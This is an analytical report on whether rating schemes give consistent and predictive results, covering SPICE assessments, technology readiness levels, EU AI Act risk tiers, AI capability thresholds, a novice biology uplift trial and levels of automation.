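*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, describes a 1996 trial at an aircraft manufacturer in Britain. Assessors worked in pairs, one from outside the company and one from inside. Both attended the same interviews but took separate notes, and each graded a list of practices as not, partially, largely or fully adequate before conferring. The pairs rated 21 process instances (a process as one project carries it out, for example), covering 15 processes.

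El Emam and colleagues tested whether kappa was significantly above 0.4 for each process. Nine processes passed, four of them with perfect agreement, and six failed.

| Process that failed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate and test software | 94% | 0.65 |
| Perform peer reviews | 74% | 0.50 |
| Define the process | 50% | 0.37 |
| Implement software design | 57% | 0.33 |
| Perform quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 |
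| Maintain system and software | 16% | −0.13 |

The first of these is hardly a failure, because the assessors disagreed on only one of 18 practices. But nearly all the other practices received the same grade as one another, and with so little variation the data could not rule out a kappa below 0.4.

In three of the other processes, one assessor was consistently harsher than the other. The insider who rated maintenance, the company's chief systems designer, gave much lower grades than the outsider. The insider who rated quality assurance was more generous than the outsider, and defended his grades by saying he knew things the interviewees had not mentioned. The same outsider was also the harsher assessor on process definition, and the data could not show who was right.

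In the remaining two cases, software implementation and peer reviews, neither assessor was consistently harsher. El Emam and colleagues suggested that the assessors disagreed because the definitions were unclear, the four grades were confusing or there was too little evidence. The grades do seem to have been partly responsible for the disagreement on software implementation. Merging the top two and the bottom two raised agreement from 57 to 88 per cent and kappa from 0.33 to 0.68, so the assessors mostly agreed on whether a practice was broadly adequate but often differed on its exact grade.

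### Why later trials did better

Agreement was higher in a later trial at the French drug company Sanofi. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports weighted kappas of 0.60 to 0.86 for five broad attributes across 40 process instances, and 0.70 for the resulting levels. Merging grades did not substantially improve agreement this time. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) also found generally high agreement, except on one practice.

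Several things had changed since the trial in Britain. Both assessors at Sanofi were outsiders, so an insider's loyalties or private knowledge could not cause them to disagree. One had already assessed about 150 process instances and the other about 90, while the insiders in Britain had taken a five-day course the week before. The grades were now defined by how much evidence there was that the organisation had achieved something. Where the standard was still vague, the assessors added their own detail. For delivering and installing software, they added steps such as identifying the customer's duties and checking the delivery before installation.

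Part of the improvement may come from the statistics, because Simon and colleagues used weighted kappa. Their assessors also rated broad attributes instead of individual practices. Simon and colleagues studied only one pair of assessors at one company, and warned that another pair might agree less.

In each trial, the assessors all attended the same interviews. This shared evidence probably raised agreement in both trials, but it can't explain the improvement from one to the other. Two teams that held their own interviews would learn different things and might reach different levels even if they applied the rubric identically. Simon and colleagues avoided separate interviews because of the cost, and because interviewees might learn the "right" answers the first time. For AI, the equivalent difference is between two people reading one test report and two laboratories testing the model independently.

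Even small disagreements can change a level. Under the rules at Sanofi, a process reached level 2 only if the organisation had fully achieved its basic purpose and at least largely achieved two management attributes. Suppose two assessors agreed that both attributes were at least largely achieved, but one rated the basic purpose "fully" achieved and the other "largely". The first would put the process at level 2 and the second at level 1.

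How high kappa should be is also a matter of judgement. A common guide calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its creators admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. In *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, El Emam (1998) instead collected kappas for 70 process instances from the trials. A quarter were below about 0.44, half below 0.62 and three-quarters below 0.78. Assessors can use these figures to compare themselves with their peers, but a rating that is more reliable than most may still not be reliable enough to decide who wins a contract. El Emam knew of no clear basis, economic or otherwise, for setting that standard.

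### What users of technology readiness levels report

Some of the evidence on technology readiness levels (TRLs) comes from interviews. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) spoke to staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 difficulties with the scale, two of which were subjectivity and imprecision.

Subjectivity is hard to avoid because the person who knows a technology best is often the one developing it. A manager at the tractor maker John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will inevitably rate it higher than others do. Imprecision comes from words such as "demonstration" and "validation", which do not specify a test. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer would ask for a physical test while another, having read the same definition, would accept a simulation.

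Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, asked practitioners which difficulties with the scale were most and least important. Practitioners considered problems of system complexity, such as getting separate technologies to work together, more critical than disagreement between assessors. This counts in the scale's favour, although people may underestimate disagreement if they seldom see two independent ratings of the same technology.

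Bakke and Haskins (2018), in *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox*, tested how well people understand TRLs. They gave a few dozen people, mostly in product development, 18 typical descriptions of TRLs and asked them not to look up the scale. Respondents did best on levels 1 and 9, but even there only 57 per cent of answers were correct. They were most confused about levels 5 to 7. Most were not experienced users, with a median knowledge of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the results are better evidence of how intuitive the levels are than of how trained assessors would perform.

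This confusion matters because the US Department of Defense expects technologies to reach TRL 6 before full system development and TRL 7 before production. Consistent wording alone may not prevent it. Bakke and Haskins compared definitions from 18 sources and found that those of TRL 6 varied least, yet respondents still confused TRL 6 with the levels next to it. Many sources describe it as little more than a more complicated TRL 5.

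Bakke and Haskins also cite a 2009 survey in which technology developers and managers saw the same data and gave ratings up to three levels apart. One cause was the phrase "relevant environment". Developers tended to think real environments were too expensive for testing, while managers thought simulations were too unrealistic.

### Sorting systems under the EU AI Act

For the EU AI Act, agreement means that different readers of the law put the same system in the same tier. In appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German team classified more than 100 business systems under drafts of the law. It judged 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40 per cent, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The law did not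 cause all of this uncertainty. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the team sometimes lacked details about a system.

Assessors were undecided less often under the final law. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classified the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI startups and left 69, or 11 per cent, undecided. It classed 142 as high-risk, so the true share was between 23 and 34 per cent, depending on the undecided cases. The final text may be clearer, but the sample was also different, and so was the method, which combined a language model with legal expertise and manual checks.

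Both percentages measure how often a team could not decide. They don't measure interrater agreement, because two teams that both feel certain can still reach different answers.

Comparisons between people and language models come slightly closer to testing whether assessors agree. For *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers sorted 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into three risk classes to check a language model's answers. The model's answers differed from the final human classification for 15 per cent of the uses. The human classification rated 58 per cent as high-risk and 41 per cent as low-risk. If the model used the classes in the same proportions, kappa between the two would be about 0.70.

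Some boundaries between levels seem easier to judge than others. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a system that classified written scenarios scored 0.87 for prohibited uses and 0.85 for high-risk ones, on a measure where 1 means no errors. The two lower tiers were difficult to separate, and the choice between them often depended on keywords. The high scores may be too optimistic for real products, because each scenario specified an AI system's role, field, input data and intended use, and companies often describe their products less fully.

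*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a proper agreement test, but its raters classified the law's requirements rather than AI systems. Four raters independently sorted 87 requirements for high-risk systems into categories, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI, a question that took more expert judgement. As in the SPICE trials, the same rubric gave good agreement in some places and mediocre agreement in others.

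The people who apply the tiers in practice will often be less specialised than these raters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must classify their own systems. Part of the test for high risk is whether significant harm is likely. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) examines how practitioners classify systems with a web-based tool, and describes applying the rules in practice as "far from straightforward".

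More examples might help practitioners. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026). Researchers could test the guidelines by asking two groups of practitioners to classify the same systems and giving only one group the examples.

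### Grading company safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks using a procedure that encouraged consensus. One researcher scored most of the criteria and a second scored those on governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This process probably made the scores more consistent, but it does not show how closely the researchers would have agreed working separately, and the team did not report a kappa.

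Stelling and colleagues' rubric requires fine distinctions. A company gets 25 per cent for a criterion it has "partially addressed" and 50 per cent for one it has "moderately addressed". They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about such cases, and they published the reasons for all 780 scores so that readers could check them. They also disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Outside graders can thus have ties to the companies they grade, much like the insiders in the first SPICE trial.

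Other graders have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while a project called AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. This is weak evidence of unreliable grading, because AI Lab Watch also considered what companies do beyond their written frameworks. But headline "safety" scores can evidently measure quite different things.

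### What experts agree on about thresholds

In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked experts how AI thresholds should work (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

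| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Crossing a capability threshold should lead to extra safeguards | 1.23 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should be numerical, or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
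| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts therefore supported having levels, including several tiers, but doubted that anyone could yet measure them well. They were less sure whether thresholds should be numerical, with 32 per cent neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and were most divided on whether to define some thresholds by the amount of computation used in training.

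Private-sector participants also gave the statement about the limits of current tests a lower mean score (0.67) than the others did (1.46). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never directly asked participants whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey questions may have implied that they were.

The survey collected opinions about rules, and experts who agree that a threshold should exist may still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Some of its wording was also ambiguous. Participants strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (mean 1.47), but that could mean that thresholds should survive changes in technology or that somebody should update them often, which are nearly opposite demands.

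### Words that allow two readings

Real thresholds contain similar words. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed "red lines", abilities that no AI system should have or actions that none should take. Schuett and colleagues reprint them. The table quotes from two of them, on weapons and cyberattacks, and from Anthropic's current threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

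| Wording | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly" help people with a basic technical background (Anthropic) | many more of them succeed | most of them succeed |
| a basic technical background (Anthropic) | any science degree | a degree that included laboratory work in biology |
| "substantially increase" the ability to design weapons of mass destruction (red line) | compared with using a search engine | compared with using other AI models |
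| "autonomously execute" cyberattacks (red line) | with no human involvement | after a person chooses the target |
| "serious financial losses" (red line) | enough to ruin the victim | enough to affect a whole industry |

Better data would not settle these disagreements. Suppose 50 novices attempt a laboratory task with an AI model and 50 attempt it without one. Three succeed with the model and one without. One assessor might say that the model tripled the success rate, and another that 94 per cent of people with the model still failed. A statistician could add that the difference could easily be due to chance, which is what "not significant" means in a scientific paper. All three have read the results correctly, but they mean different things by "significantly".

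A company could easily reduce some of this vagueness by stating the comparison group, defining a novice and naming the smallest increase in success that counts. The red line against a system acting to "unduly" increase its power is harder to make precise, because assessors first have to decide how much power an AI system ought to have, which they cannot do by measurement.

Precise wording has a drawback too, because the easiest thing to measure may be the wrong thing. Two people with the same records would almost always agree on whether a developer had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. But the experts in the survey agreed, with a mean of 1.20, that training computation alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. A vaguer threshold may describe the danger better, even if assessors agree on it less often.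 It also lets them consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

Companies can measure how much their assessors disagree by copying the SPICE procedure. Two groups would read the same test results and record their ratings separately before meeting to agree on a level. Because there are few frontier models, the groups could also rate older models and invented test reports, including many cases close to the threshold. If they often disagreed about those cases, the company could rewrite the threshold before applying it to a new model.

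## Outcome studies: do levels predict what happens?

Even if all assessors agree on a level, it is of little use unless it predicts something, such as which projects will run late or which AI models can help someone cause harm. The best evidence that levels can predict outcomes comes from technology readiness levels (TRLs). American weapons programmes that began with well-tested technology have had much shorter delays, and probably smaller cost overruns, than those that did not.

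### Technology readiness, cost and delay

The main figures come from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a review of 62 weapons programmes. Programme offices told GAO what each weapon's critical technologies were and which TRL each had reached when full development began. GAO counted a programme as mature only if all of these technologies were at TRL 7 or above, meaning a prototype had worked in a realistic environment, such as a test aircraft. For satellites it accepted TRL 6, because testing in space is difficult. GAO thus sorted the programmes into two groups without doing any arithmetic on the levels.

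| | All technologies mature at the start | Some technologies immature |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | under 1 month | over 20 months |
| Growth in development cost, weighted average | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Growth in development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Growth in cost per unit, weighted average | under 1% | 30% |
| Growth in cost per unit, simple average | 21% | 31% |

The comparison covers only 37 programmes, although Olechowski and colleagues cite it as a study of 62, because GAO did not know the TRLs at the start of development for the rest. Only about six of the 37 (16 per cent) were mature at that point. Many programmes were also still under way, so the figures compare the first full cost estimate with the latest one, not with the final cost.

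GAO's headline figures are weighted averages, which give expensive programmes more influence. One aircraft, the Joint Strike Fighter, made up more than a third of the total cost of the 27 programmes for which GAO had complete data. When every programme counts equally, the difference in development cost is still large, but the difference in cost per unit shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10. One group has only about six programmes, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. GAO left Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, out of a related average because that one programme would have raised the growth in unit cost from 39 to 90 per cent.

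The results also suggest that the levels are in the right order. The Defense Department required only TRL 6, at which a prototype has worked in a relevant but less realistic environment. About a third of the programmes met this standard, and their development costs grew by 8.4 per cent on average. That group appears to include the mature programmes, so average cost growth among those that had reached only TRL 6 must have been higher. If the two parts of the group cost about the same, growth was roughly 3 per cent at TRL 7, 14 per cent at TRL 6 and more than 32 per cent below TRL 6.

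A low TRL may not have caused all of the extra cost. An ambitious new aircraft needs more untested technology than an upgrade to an old one, and it might run over budget even if its designers waited for every part to mature. GAO also found that programme managers had reasons to underestimate costs because they depended on continued funding. A manager who accepts an immature technology may also accept an unrealistic budget. In most cases GAO did not check the programme offices' ratings, some of which described decisions made years earlier. Officials who knew that a technology had caused trouble may have remembered it as less mature than they had judged it to be at the time.

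A low TRL is a useful warning to someone setting a budget, whether it causes delays or is just more common in ambitious projects. These doubts matter more to someone who wants to hold a programme back until its technologies reach TRL 7, because waiting might save much less than the table suggests.

### Later studies of weapons programmes

GAO had found almost the same contrast in its previous annual review of 52 programmes. Development costs grew by 4.8 per cent with mature technologies and 34.9 per cent with immature ones. But this does not independently confirm the result, because GAO reviews many of the same programmes year after year. In *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) found at least three years of data in GAO's reports for 80 of the 120 systems that were not ships.

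Katz and colleagues analysed 32 of these systems, at least a dozen of which were also among the 27 in GAO's 2007 comparison of costs and schedules. In these early results, systems with more mature technology had shorter delays and less growth in unit cost. The researchers fitted their curves to averages for systems grouped by maturity, which hides how much systems of the same maturity differ. The almost perfect fit therefore doesn't mean that a TRL can predict the cost of an individual weapon.

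A later study of 37 systems (the count is from Olechowski and colleagues) did not find the link with cost. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found that following GAO's standard for technology maturity affected delays but not costs. Design maturity, which they measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. Katz's dissertation of the same title found little evidence that the Defense Department's own, lower standards affected either.

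In the dissertation *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*, Walan agrees that earlier research had linked technology maturity with delay but had not shown a significant link between a system's overall maturity and its cost growth. Walan then combined each system's TRLs into a new index that did predict the risk of cost growth. The best test of such an index is whether it predicts costs in programmes not used to build it.

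GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) provides contrary evidence on cost. GAO tested eight recommended practices on 17 programmes that had reached production, and linked three of the practices to significantly lower growth in both cost and schedule. One was to show, before development began, that all critical technologies were close to their final form and worked in a relevant environment. This is roughly the lower standard for which Katz had found little support. GAO's higher standard, a demonstration in a realistic environment, was not among the three, perhaps because few programmes had met it. GAO called the analysis exploratory, and 17 programmes are too few to settle which standard is better.

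These studies give fairly good evidence that immature technology predicts delay, and mixed evidence that it predicts higher costs. They support a single cutoff at about TRL 6 or 7. None of them tested whether projects at TRL 4 do better than projects at TRL 3, so they are not evidence that all nine levels help predict outcomes.

### Does holding an assessment help?

Azizian, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating technology readiness, system quality, and program performance*, surveyed 223 engineers, managers and executives from defence programmes. They found that conducting a formal readiness assessment did not significantly predict a system's quality or a programme's performance. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the survey asked about holding an assessment, not about the level it assigned, and the level could still predict both outcomes.

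Programmes that did more of the engineering work an assessment calls for, such as building prototypes and testing them in relevant environments, tended to report better results. Azizian and colleagues call the relationship strong in their conference presentation, *A Model for Measuring the Correlation Between TRA and Enabling Engineering Activities* (2011), but the correlations with programme performance are modest. They range from 0.25 to 0.43 for cost, schedule, customer satisfaction and productivity, which means the engineering work accounted for between 6 and 18 per cent of the variation in each. The same people reported both the work and its results, so someone who thought well of a programme may have given it high marks for everything.

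Azizian infers in a dissertation that formal assessments may add little when engineers already do this work properly. An assessment could still help by making a careless programme do the work, but that did not always happen. Azizian and colleagues interviewed 11 senior executives and learned that many programmes had skipped prototypes or realistic tests because of the cost, and that most did not use technology readiness levels to judge maturity.

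A better test of TRLs may soon be possible. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes a fast route for developing weapons that programmes are supposed to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies. GAO did not compare their results with those of the other 22, but the programmes have a common deadline and a record of how mature their technology was at entry. Researchers could check whether the 18 deliver a usable weapon on time less often than the rest.

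### Better-run companies and higher maturity levels

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) spread before anyone had tested whether its levels predicted results. El Emam and Goldenson cite estimates that organisations had undergone thousands of CMM assessments and spent billions of dollars on CMM-based improvements. One critic wrote that solid evidence on quality and productivity at the five levels was lacking. Another admitted "we still can't prove it", despite firmly believing in improving software processes.

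By 1999 El Emam and Goldenson considered the evidence extensive. They concluded that assessments could be an effective tool for improvement, and that improving software processes had helped organisations raise the quality of their products and meet budgets and schedules. This is a weaker claim than that each higher level brings fewer defects or greater productivity. Goldenson also worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which had created the CMM, so the review was not fully independent.

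Even a clear link between levels and performance would be hard to interpret, because well-run companies are likely both to score higher and to write better software. Suppose that 50 of 100 suppliers are well run and deliver 80 per cent of their projects on time, while the other 50 deliver 40 per cent on time. Reaching level 3 has no effect on delivery, but 40 of the well-run suppliers reach it and only 10 of the others do. If every supplier has the same number of projects, those at level 3 will deliver 72 per cent on time and the rest 48 per cent.

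A buyer such as the US Department of Defense could use this difference without knowing why the better suppliers had higher levels. But it would mislead a supplier deciding whether to pay to reach level 3, because in this example the spending would bring no improvement. The difference would also stop helping the buyer if the badly run suppliers learned to pass the assessment without changing how they worked. Once all 100 suppliers were at level 3, those at that level would deliver an average of 60 per cent of their projects on time, the same as the whole industry.

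Following the same companies as they move up the levels removes some of this problem, because it compares each company with its own past. But companies often start an improvement programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better anyway. Companies whose programmes fail also have little reason to publish the results. The most reliable method would be to choose at random which companies first get help to reach a higher level, and compare them with those still waiting.

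### A laboratory trial with novices

For an AI threshold, the equivalent question is whether people can do more harm with a model that crosses it. Researchers can't ethically test this with a real weapon, but they can test whether a model helps people with related, legitimate work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time.

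The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

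The participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. After a pipetting exercise, they could attempt three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together these imitate the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A fifth task was to measure RNA. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

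| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, so the main result shows no benefit. The models may have helped with growing cells, where successful participants who had them also finished about six days earlier. But the only significant difference in success rates comes from an analysis that excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and excluding them can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

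Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress. They tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times as likely, a modest reduction, to 2.62 times.

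These models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues had to explain why they helped novices so little. Novices may not know what to ask, as the experts who write test questions do, or recognize when an answer is wrong, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Some practical skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have needed more practice with the models, although those who used them more did not do better at growing cells.

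The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With the much lower rate they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

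### What the trial means for thresholds

Participants could use several models, including Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections a month before the trial began. The result does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because the company had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold, and the trial could not rule that out either. Its data are compatible with models making people anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to complete the core tasks. Whether 2.6 times would count as significant help depends on how "significantly" is defined in the threshold.

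The trial also did not test whether a higher level predicts more help. Participants could switch freely between models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had only ASL-2 protections. The trial therefore measured the value of having all the leading models and did not show whether Opus 4 was more useful than Sonnet 4.

The trial weakens the argument for assigning a high level based on a written biology test, because a high score is not enough to show that a model will help a novice in a laboratory. The score may be better evidence that the model will help experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a more precise question. A company that bases a threshold for novices on written tests may therefore raise its safeguards too early. That could still be sensible if the alternative is to wait for a trial while people are already using the model.

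### Why outcome evidence for AI is scarce

Catastrophes are rare, so years without one are weak evidence about the risk. Even if the chance of a catastrophe caused with the help of AI were 45 per cent every year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of five years passing without one. Ruling out a risk of 1 per cent a year with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

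Safeguards can also make an accurate threshold look wrong. Suppose a company rates one model High for cybersecurity and another below High. Without safeguards, criminals would use the first in ten successful attacks a year and the second in two. The company adds safeguards only to the first, and they prevent nine of the ten attacks. Researchers would then count one attack with the more dangerous model and two with the less dangerous one. To compare a model's level with its observed use in attacks, they would also need to know how many people used the model, how many attempts the safeguards blocked, and how many attackers switched to another model.

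GAO could compare weapons programmes that had mature technology with those that did not because the Defense Department let many go ahead before reaching TRL 7, against GAO's advice. The more closely AI companies follow their own rules, the less anyone will learn about what happens when a dangerous model has no safeguards. Trials can avoid this problem by removing safeguards under controlled conditions, as Hong and colleagues did.

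But trials are slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was under way. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. By then, some specialised biology models made fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses that had held participants back. By contrast, a major weapons programme can take more than ten years to deliver anything, so its TRL at the start of development is still relevant when auditors see the outcome.

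Trials must also be large to detect a modest benefit. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without a model, researchers need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with the usual two-sided test. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Measuring partial progress requires fewer participants, because many more people complete the early steps than finish the whole task.

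Researchers could test a threshold directly by randomly assigning novices to use the internet alone, a model below the threshold, or a model above it, and comparing how far each group gets. If the group with the higher-rated model got no further than the group with the lower-rated one, the company would have reason to doubt that its threshold separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Researchers would still need to show that progress through the early steps makes people more likely to finish, which Hong and colleagues suggested but did not establish.

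## Levels of autonomy in cars, control rooms and AI agents

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments that compare people working at different levels of a scheme, although the levels describe automation rather than danger. The idea of levels in this field dates back to 1978. Airlines, shipping organisations, the US military and carmakers have used such levels long enough to discover some of their faults.

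### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known list began with Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. No robot of the time could do such work alone, so a person and a computer had to share it. In the version that engineers usually quote, the levels are:

| Level | What the computer does |
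|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help |
| 2 | offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | suggests one |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person |

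The steps between levels differ in kind. Going from level 4 to level 5 changes who carries out the action, while levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the list more seriously than he expected.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor, or do the reverse. The original scale applied mainly to the third stage.

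Rating each stage separately describes machines better than a single ladder does, but it makes them harder to rank. Suppose each of the four stages can have no automation, a little or a lot, which gives 81 possible designs. One design clearly has more automation than another if it has more at some stage and less at none. Only three-eighths of all pairs can be ranked this way. In the rest, each design has more automation than the other at some stage, so ranking them requires a rule about which stages count for more.

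### What changes as automation increases

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included air traffic control, flying drones and running an industrial process. The team counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within the same stage or automated a later stage. None of the experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a late one, so the team never had to decide which of those was more automated.

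For each experiment they ranked the degrees of automation and the results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Because tau uses only order, renumbering the levels without reordering them would not change it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
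| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation generally did better while it worked and worse when it failed. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The benefit is better established than the cost. Onnasch's team tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would double their P-values, leaving only the first of the four results in the table significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

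The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing or taking action. In experiments that included this shift, tau for performance after a failure was about −0.90, but only two of the six had measured that performance, and members of the same team ran both. The idea is plausible, since people who still choose each action have to keep track of the situation, but there is little evidence for a boundary at that exact point.

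### The 2018 dispute over keeping the levels

In 2018, a human factors journal opened a debate with an article by David Kaber, who had studied levels of automation since the 1990s. He acknowledged that experiments often contradicted one another and that real operators might not behave as the models predicted. He still wanted to keep the levels, because designers found them useful and had nothing better, but he proposed specifying them in more detail. In his later summary, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) called for descriptions of how people respond at each level, and gave the levels of driving automation as an example of a scheme that researchers could specify further.

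Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent about twenty years on realistic simulator studies, replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that after 65 years of imprecise predictions the field should at least consider giving up the idea. Their main objection was that the 2014 result came mostly from students doing simple laboratory tasks. They took the four experiments with other participants and added their own, with licensed nuclear operators. In normal operation, tau for the five experiments was −0.82, 0, 0, 1 and 0. In their own experiment, more automation went with better situation awareness, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction.

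The results of these five experiments differ too much to support a general rule for experts. But they are poor evidence against the lumberjack effect. Only one of the experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to take over after a failure, and it found no effect.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach, arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested for the trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had found no effect of the degree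 of automation but had not fairly tested the trade-off.

The objection has some force, because the model predicts a drawback that comes with a benefit. If extra automation gave the operators little help on an ordinary day, they may never have come to rely on it, and losing it would then have done little harm. But a designer of control rooms would still want to know why the benefit was missing. The levels therefore have some predictive value for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but no proven value for expert work.

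### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The US Department of Defense had paid for many studies of levels of autonomy by 2012, when its independent advisory board, the Defense Science Board, recommended abandoning the levels. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, concluded that the military was making too little use of proven automation, such as automatic take-off and landing, and that the debate over levels was part of the reason.

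One objection was that a level describes a whole vehicle, while people hand over individual functions. A drone might navigate by itself while a person chooses its targets, so it could be at several levels at once. Those levels might also change as the division of work shifts between take-off, the main mission and landing.

The board also objected to managers using the levels as a plan for development. Sheridan had meant his list to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given time. Managers read it as a series of milestones, and engineers tried to reach the next one by adding functions to the machine, paying less attention to the displays and controls its operators needed. According to the board, the resulting systems coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff to compensate.

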